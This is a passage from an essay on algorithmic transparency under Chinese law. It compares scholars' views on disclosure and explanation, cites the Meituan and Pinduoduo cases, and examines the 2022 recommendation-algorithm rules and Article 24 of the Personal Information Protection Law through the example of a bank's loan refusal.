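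Even so, investigators seldom need to read a neural network to discover an improper aim. The bank's managers chose what the model should maximise, and their instructions, tests and emails will usually show what they chose. Consistent with this, Huang proposes that providers give users a simple way to see direct evidence about the algorithm and, where that is too difficult or costly, open it to experts, auditors and public supervision. Inspecting the inputs, outputs and design documents would meet most of Huang's objection and go only a little further than the approach attributed to Chen.

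An also argues that transparency has value in itself, beyond supplying evidence and improving models, which other tools could do. In An's view, people who understand how an algorithm treats them can adjust to it, choose rationally, and avoid becoming mere objects of someone else's system. A lawyer in Nanjing sued the shopping platform Pinduoduo to make it disclose the algorithm behind a promotion in which users recruit friends to lower a price. An reads the suit as a sign that people fear becoming tools for winning customers.

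Publicity can also restrain a company when the law cannot easily do so. According to press reports, the food-delivery company Meituan set delivery times that put pressure on its riders and endangered traffic. An thinks it would have been difficult to meet the conditions for legal liability. Meituan nonetheless disclosed and improved its algorithm to protect its public image.

The Meituan case is a problem for Shen, who would rely mainly on accountability after the fact and use transparency as an aid in particular situations. Such accountability works only if someone can establish a breach, and Loomis shows how hard this is for a person who cannot see the formula. But the Meituan case does not show that companies should disclose everything in advance, since journalists exposed the effects on riders before the disclosure.

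Many of Shen's objections are to publication, which is only one form of transparency. If an airport published how it selects passengers for extra checks, terrorists could plan around the method. Google once published its ranking criteria, and low-quality websites used them to climb the results until Google stopped publishing them. Neither example counts against telling an individual borrower why an application failed, or letting an inspector examine the model in confidence. Shen also accepts that disclosure can be workable in some cases, such as voting machines. Open code does not guarantee safety, since the Heartbleed security flaw went unnoticed for two years in software that anyone could read.

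Xu reaches a similar position, though he starts from the view that disclosure is the exception. People may still demand that an algorithm be fair, and the law can secure this through filing with a regulator, explanations, testing and third-party supervision. Xu treats an explanation as a substitute for public disclosure, while An treats it as a form of transparency, so their disagreement is partly about words. Neither would force companies to publish source code. An would only encourage it, because ordinary people cannot read code and publication may expose trade secrets.

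This middle ground has become common. Cui Dong and Xia Yupei (2024), in *算法透明的困境及规制路径研究* ("The Difficulties of Algorithmic Transparency and How to Regulate It"), call complete transparency neither realistic nor reasonable and prefer limited transparency suited to the setting. In practice, Xu and An differ mainly over who must justify the outcome. Xu would require the person who wants disclosure to show why the case is exceptional, while An would give individuals a right to ask and make the company justify a refusal. An's rule is better for the shop owner, who cannot show what is wrong with a model before seeing any of it.

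### What Chinese rules require

An traces how China's regulators moved from requiring transparency to encouraging it within a few months. Guidance from September 2021 said that algorithms should (应) be transparent, and a draft of the rules on recommendation algorithms took the same position. The final rules, published that December and in force since 1 March 2022, only "encourage" (鼓励) providers to make their rules for searching, ranking and pushing content more transparent. An takes this as a sign that the rule-makers doubted whether it was wise to require transparency.

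The rules are stricter about procedure. Article 16 requires providers to tell users when a recommendation algorithm is in use. Providers must also offer a convenient way to turn recommendations off, which a commentary translated by CSIS describes as a global precedent. Users have a firm right to be notified and to opt out, but no comparable right to learn how the ranking works. This is closer to due process than to transparency. An complains, however, that the fines for failing to notify users are low.

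Someone who registered on the government's algorithm filing system found that a company had to enter its identity and some basic information, but the fields for the model and its training data were marked optional. A regulator who relied on the form alone might know who runs an algorithm without knowing what kind of model it is.

The Personal Information Protection Law sets a higher standard than the recommendation rules and, as a statute, outranks them. A provider therefore still has the duties of transparency and explanation in Article 24, despite the rules' softer wording. A person can also refuse a decision that a company made solely by automated means if it significantly affects their interests. Article 24 applies to companies as well as the state, so it gives the shop owner a legal basis that American due process would not.

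How much the bank must explain is less certain. An suggests a procedure like the one shareholders use to request inspection of a company's accounts. The applicant would ask in writing, and the bank would have to answer within a fixed time and give reasons for any refusal. A court could review the refusal. The bank could decline to describe the whole model, but it would normally have to say why it had rejected this application and what would have changed the result.

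Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen (2024), who work at a district court in Shanghai, argue in *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* ("Judicial Development and Review of the Rules on Explaining Algorithms") that the vague wording of Article 24 has also left courts without a consistent way to review explanations. They propose that judges ask whether the decision had a significant effect, whether the content of the explanation was lawful and reasonable, whether it was detailed enough for the setting, and what civil liability follows if it was not. The loan refusal would probably count as a significant effect, and the bank's single sentence, which said only that the application had failed, would probably not be detailed enough.
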